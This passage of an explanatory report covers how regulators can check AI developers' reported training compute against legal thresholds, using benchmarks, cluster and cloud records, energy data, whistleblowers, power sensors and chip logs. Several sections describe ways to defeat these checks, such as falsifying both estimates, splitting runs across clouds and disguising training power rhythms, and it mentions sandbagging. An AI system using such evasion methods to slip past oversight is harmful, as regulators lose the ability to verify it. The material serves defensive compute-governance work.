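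Moving a threshold changes which developers are close to it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26, because the present one also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25 for large American developers. If other laboratories' models are about as large as Anthropic's, current leading models fall on both sides of 10^26, and the way synthetic data or rollouts are counted could decide whether one of them qualifies. At 10^25, most leading models would probably be several times above the threshold, and the models close to it would mostly come from smaller developers.

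## How regulators and outsiders can check a reported total

Anyone can compare a reported total with public information about the model. A regulator can also ask the developer for its records, obtain data from the company that owns the chips, protect whistleblowers and, in principle, inspect the chips themselves. The table lists these checks from least to most intrusive, and its sizes are rough.

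| Check | Data it needs | Understatement it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Public test results | About fivefold or more | Efficient and distilled models look larger than they are |
| List of clusters | Number of chips and dates | Only a total that the chips could not have avoided or reached | Nothing about what the chips did |
| Developer's two estimates | Inputs to both formulas | More than about twofold | The developer can falsify both |
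| Energy records | Metered electricity, chip type, precision | About twofold at best | The energy figure may itself come from the compute estimate |
| Cloud records | Chip-hours, utilisation | Even modest omissions of chip-hours | No record of which work counts |
| Whistleblowers | An informed employee | Any size | Nobody may come forward |
| Power sensors | A meter the operator can't alter | Undeclared periods of training | No FLOP total |
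| Chip logs | Saved weights and inspections | Undeclared runs of at least twice the chosen limit | The technology isn't ready |

### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an outsider can estimate a model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI does this for language models whose developers disclose too little for any other method. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

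Epoch AI tested the method on held-out models whose compute it already knew. The 2.2-fold average error has a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model held out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The method puts Qwen2.5 72B on the wrong side of the European threshold. If fivefold errors can occur even when a developer reports honestly, a report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP becomes suspicious only when the estimate from the scores is about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP or more.

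The method is less reliable for newer models because, as algorithms improve, a given score takes less compute, and curves fitted to older models then overestimate the total. For this reason Epoch AI left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it estimated this way. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation to answer each question. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning training can achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. That figure rests on limited data, but an error of that size would make a developer that honestly reported 9 × 10^24 appear to have concealed a run of nearly 10^26.

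*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it easier to compare a model with others released at the same time. It also estimates faster gains in algorithmic efficiency than most earlier work. Even with a common scale, a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute doesn't prove that the total is too low, because its developer may be more efficient than its competitors.

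Distillation has a similar effect. A student model owes part of its ability to its teacher's training, which the European Commission lets the provider leave out of the total. Developers can also cause the opposite error by making a model underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. If a model scores far above what its reported compute suggests, a regulator has grounds to ask about teacher models, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the score doesn't prove that the report is false. Benchmarks are probably most useful for choosing which models to examine, and Erben and colleagues suggest using them for spot checks on models reported as clearly below the threshold.

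### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed models

Benchmarks are only one of Epoch AI's methods. According to its *Estimation* page, its researchers prefer to count operations from the model's size and data, because estimates from hardware usually require a guess about utilisation. When developers publish neither, the researchers combine whatever details are available, such as cluster size, run dates or remarks about cost.

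Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute from its known training cost and the price a cloud company charged for chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from comments by Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its central estimate was 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the range was still ninefold, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

The database grades each entry by the width of its 90% interval. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has an interval from just under 10^24 to over 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

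Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is among the newest models on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but calls the figure speculative. Epoch AI reasoned that the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is entirely above the European threshold but includes values both below and above the Californian one.

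Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which suggests that outside estimates of its models' training compute tend to be high. The statement covers models later than Opus 4, so it doesn't correct the figure for that model.

### What a list of clusters can rule out

A regulator that knows how many chips a developer had, and for how long, can calculate the most compute the developer could have used. The table assumes H100s running for 90 days.

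| Chips | FLOP at 40% utilisation, 16-bit | FLOP at full 16-bit speed | FLOP at full 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

At 40% utilisation, the larger cluster performs 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so the developer could clearly have trained a model above the European threshold. But the same records would also fit a developer that trained four separate models with 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP each, or spent most of the 90 days running experiments and serving customers.

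The calculation is more useful for showing that a developer stayed below a threshold. A developer with 1,000 chips could not have reached 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit precision, and in 8-bit precision it would have needed 65% utilisation throughout.

Erben and colleagues suggest compiling a list of clusters from public announcements, reporting duties and chip vendors' sales records. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit precision. The 10,000-chip cluster is a tenth of that size but can train a model using three times the European compute threshold, so a European register would need a much lower cut-off.

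Outsiders already track part of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five leading developers. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A list limited to the best-known labs would therefore miss much of the capacity available for runs near 10^25 FLOP.

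Satellite images and energy tracking could reveal undeclared clusters. Such monitoring is intrusive, so Erben and colleagues would use it only as a last resort for developers suspected of persistent fraud.

### What the AI Office can demand

A European regulator needs legal powers to obtain anything beyond public information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documentation and information from providers. Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the AI Office has also been able to request access to the models themselves since August 2026, and that the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

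Because training compute is one of the criteria for systemic risk, the office's first formal requests in August concerned compute figures at least indirectly.

The 36 people in Stan's headline work in the unit that evaluates models. If about 15 new models a year fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the unit could plausibly review the calculation for each, although it also has to test what models can do. It could not inspect data centres on any scale.

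Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of those data centres are outside Europe, beyond the Commission's direct reach. The Commission can ask a provider for its own invoices and logs, because the provider takes on duties by selling in Europe. But to obtain records from an American cloud company or enter its buildings, the Commission would need to enforce European law abroad or get help from the American government.

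### Comparing the developer's two estimates

The simplest check on documents is to ask for both an architecture-based and a hardware-based estimate, with the inputs to each. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two as evidence of non-compliance. They note that honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

There is a wide range between honest errors and the tenfold limit. Suppose a developer uses 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 9 × 10^24, falsifying only the number of training tokens. Its chip records will still give about 2.7 × 10^25. This threefold gap is larger than honest errors usually produce, but far below the limit.

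A tenfold gap between estimates does not prove dishonesty. The two estimates for the Commission's Model H differ by that much, most likely because its chips ran at very low utilisation. A regulator would do better to ask for an explanation whenever the gap exceeds about twofold than to treat any particular gap as proof.

A developer can defeat the comparison by falsifying both sets of figures consistently. If the developer in the example also divided its chip-hours by three, the two estimates would agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator only compares one set of the provider's figures with another. Comparing several providers helps a little, for instance by showing that one of them claims to have trained an equally large model in a third of the usual chip-hours. Otherwise the regulator needs records that someone other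 than the provider created.

### Energy records

Electricity use can be one of those records. Epoch AI estimates the power that a training run draws by multiplying four numbers:

power = number of chips × power per chip × 1.82 × 1.08

Regulators can check a reported total against the electricity used for training. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying that by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building overheads, as of 2025, gives about 1.38 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, 10^25 FLOP takes 7.0 million H100-hours, or about 9.7 gigawatt-hours. A provider that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP but used 30 gigawatt-hours for training would have to explain why it used more than three times the expected electricity.

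The calculation depends on where energy is measured. The chips use about half the energy of the whole building (1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 2), so a regulator who confused the two measurements would get a total that was wrong by a factor of about two. Mistaking 8-bit for 16-bit training causes another twofold error.

Even with those details settled, power is an imprecise guide to computation. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that power consumption doesn't rise in proportion to performance, although calibrating the estimate for a particular device may help. A provider may also have calculated its energy figure from chip-hours, in which case the figure would match the reported hours even if they were false. Only a meter reading or an electricity bill is an independent check, and a bill for a shared building covers everything that ran there.

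### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which keep detailed records for billing and maintenance. Heim, Fist and colleagues studied privacy policies and interviewed six cloud companies to find out what those records contain.

| Type of record | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
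| Power use and traffic between computers | Yes | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Does not apply |

Billing records give an upper limit on a customer's compute, and multiplying that limit by an assumed utilisation gives an estimate. Counters on the chips can measure utilisation instead. Either way, the result covers everything the customer ran.

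Suppose a cloud company billed a developer for 10,000 H100s over 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the developer attributed 6 million of them to a new model. At 40% utilisation, those 6 million hours amount to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator could use the invoices to catch a developer that claimed to have rented only 6 million hours in total, but not one that labelled 1.1 million hours of training as experiments, even though adding those hours back would take the model past 10^25 FLOP. Experiments often use most of a project's compute, so a large share of hours not attributed to the model isn't suspicious in itself.

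Cloud companies could narrow this down by classifying workloads. A large pre-training run uses thousands of linked chips at a fairly constant speed and exchanges little data with the internet. In one study that *Governing Through the Cloud* cites, software distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers mostly created the test workloads themselves, and a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a test in which on-chip readings taken once a second identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads.

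Reinforcement learning also makes workloads harder to classify. Chips do much the same work when a model generates rollouts for training as when it serves customers, so a classifier could easily mistake compute that counts toward the total for compute that doesn't.

A developer can also split training between cloud companies or accounts, so that no single company sees the full total. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that each company track both how much compute a customer uses and how fast. This requires the right cut-off for the rate of use. The paper says that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation takes 60,000 H100s, but at the H100's ordinary 16-bit speed about 38,000 would be enough. A cloud company that watched only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some that could cross California's threshold in that time.

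The check is weaker when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google. Because it would be difficult to force foreign cloud companies to cooperate, Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of a voluntary scheme in which developers request these records from their cloud company and submit them as proof. Honest developers near the threshold might welcome this, but dishonest ones would not take part.

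### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that can't be learned from invoices, for example that managers relabelled a training run as an experiment after seeing the total. Whistleblowing can therefore reveal an understatement of any size, and it is the most direct way to learn whether the understatement was deliberate.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest secure channels for anonymous reports, open to staff at both cloud companies and AI developers. They leave it to the enforcement authority to judge whether the directive gives enough protection.

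Whether a whistleblower exposes an understated total depends partly on luck. Few employees are likely to see both the complete compute records and the figure sent to the Commission, and they would need to understand the counting rules to recognise a breach. Many also work outside the EU, where a European directive may do little to protect them from their employer. So a regulator can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that reports are accurate.

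### Power sensors

A regulator could install its own power meter instead of relying on the operator's records. During training, chips alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power, typically about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues designed software to detect this rhythm in the power supply of a whole data centre. In simulations, it identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

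They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each training step defeated the detector. The strongest form of this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same prediction error. If that held at large scale, hiding a run of 10^25 FLOP would take between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

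*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, but from a single GPU. The software learned what permitted work looked like from an initial recording, then flagged at least 99.9% of the periods in which prohibited training took place. But if the operator secretly ran training during that recording, the software could later miss hidden training without giving any sign of a fault.

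Neither system produces a FLOP total. The data-centre meter detects a regular rhythm, which some other work shares. The GPU monitor treats inference as permitted, so it would probably not flag the generation of rollouts or synthetic data. Sensors could still show that a cluster was training on days when the developer claimed it wasn't, and an investigator could then add those days to the hardware-based estimate. The evidence is still thin, since one study used simulated data and the other used a single chip.

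### Logs kept on the chips

The most intrusive proposal would have the chips themselves record what they do. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how this could work:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights.
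3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must show which training run produced those weights.

If the records are genuine, they reveal the total training compute. Inspectors can't verify them by repeating the whole run, which would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit relies on tests that could expose a forged record. Designing those tests is one of the proposal's open problems.

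Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, the limit is roughly 10^25 FLOP, and each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. About 770 inspections a year would then give a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice the limit. The calculation doesn't cover smaller runs because weights saved before a run reaches the limit don't show a violation. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would have to set the limit at half that, which would roughly double the number of inspections.

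Worldwide monitoring at 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021, but over six times the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit.

Another approach is to account for all the computation a data centre performed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that issue a receipt for each job without revealing its contents. If the receipts add up to the data centre's full capacity and none belongs to a run above the threshold, there is no compute left over for a hidden run.

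Chips may perform more operations than a developer declares because of recomputation, which repeats some calculations during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could exaggerate this difference to hide other work, an attack that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers. But repeating the entire forward pass once adds only a third to the declared compute, which limits how much recomputation an operator could plausibly claim, and even the 50% in the example would need an explanation.

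None of this is ready for use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep tamper-proof logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using secure areas of a chip to prove that training stayed below a threshold still needs research and development. The main obstacle is that the secure modes of current GPUs don't support jobs that run on several GPUs at once. Many older chips lack the necessary security features and may never get them. Shavit's proposal would also have to exempt some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling.

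Chip tracking is closer to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to stop them from being smuggled to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that such tracking was feasible. Location data would help a regulator keep its list of clusters current, but would not show what the chips computed.

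Experts disagree about whether it is possible to build chips that could prove, even to a rival government, what they had computed, and how long it would take. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.
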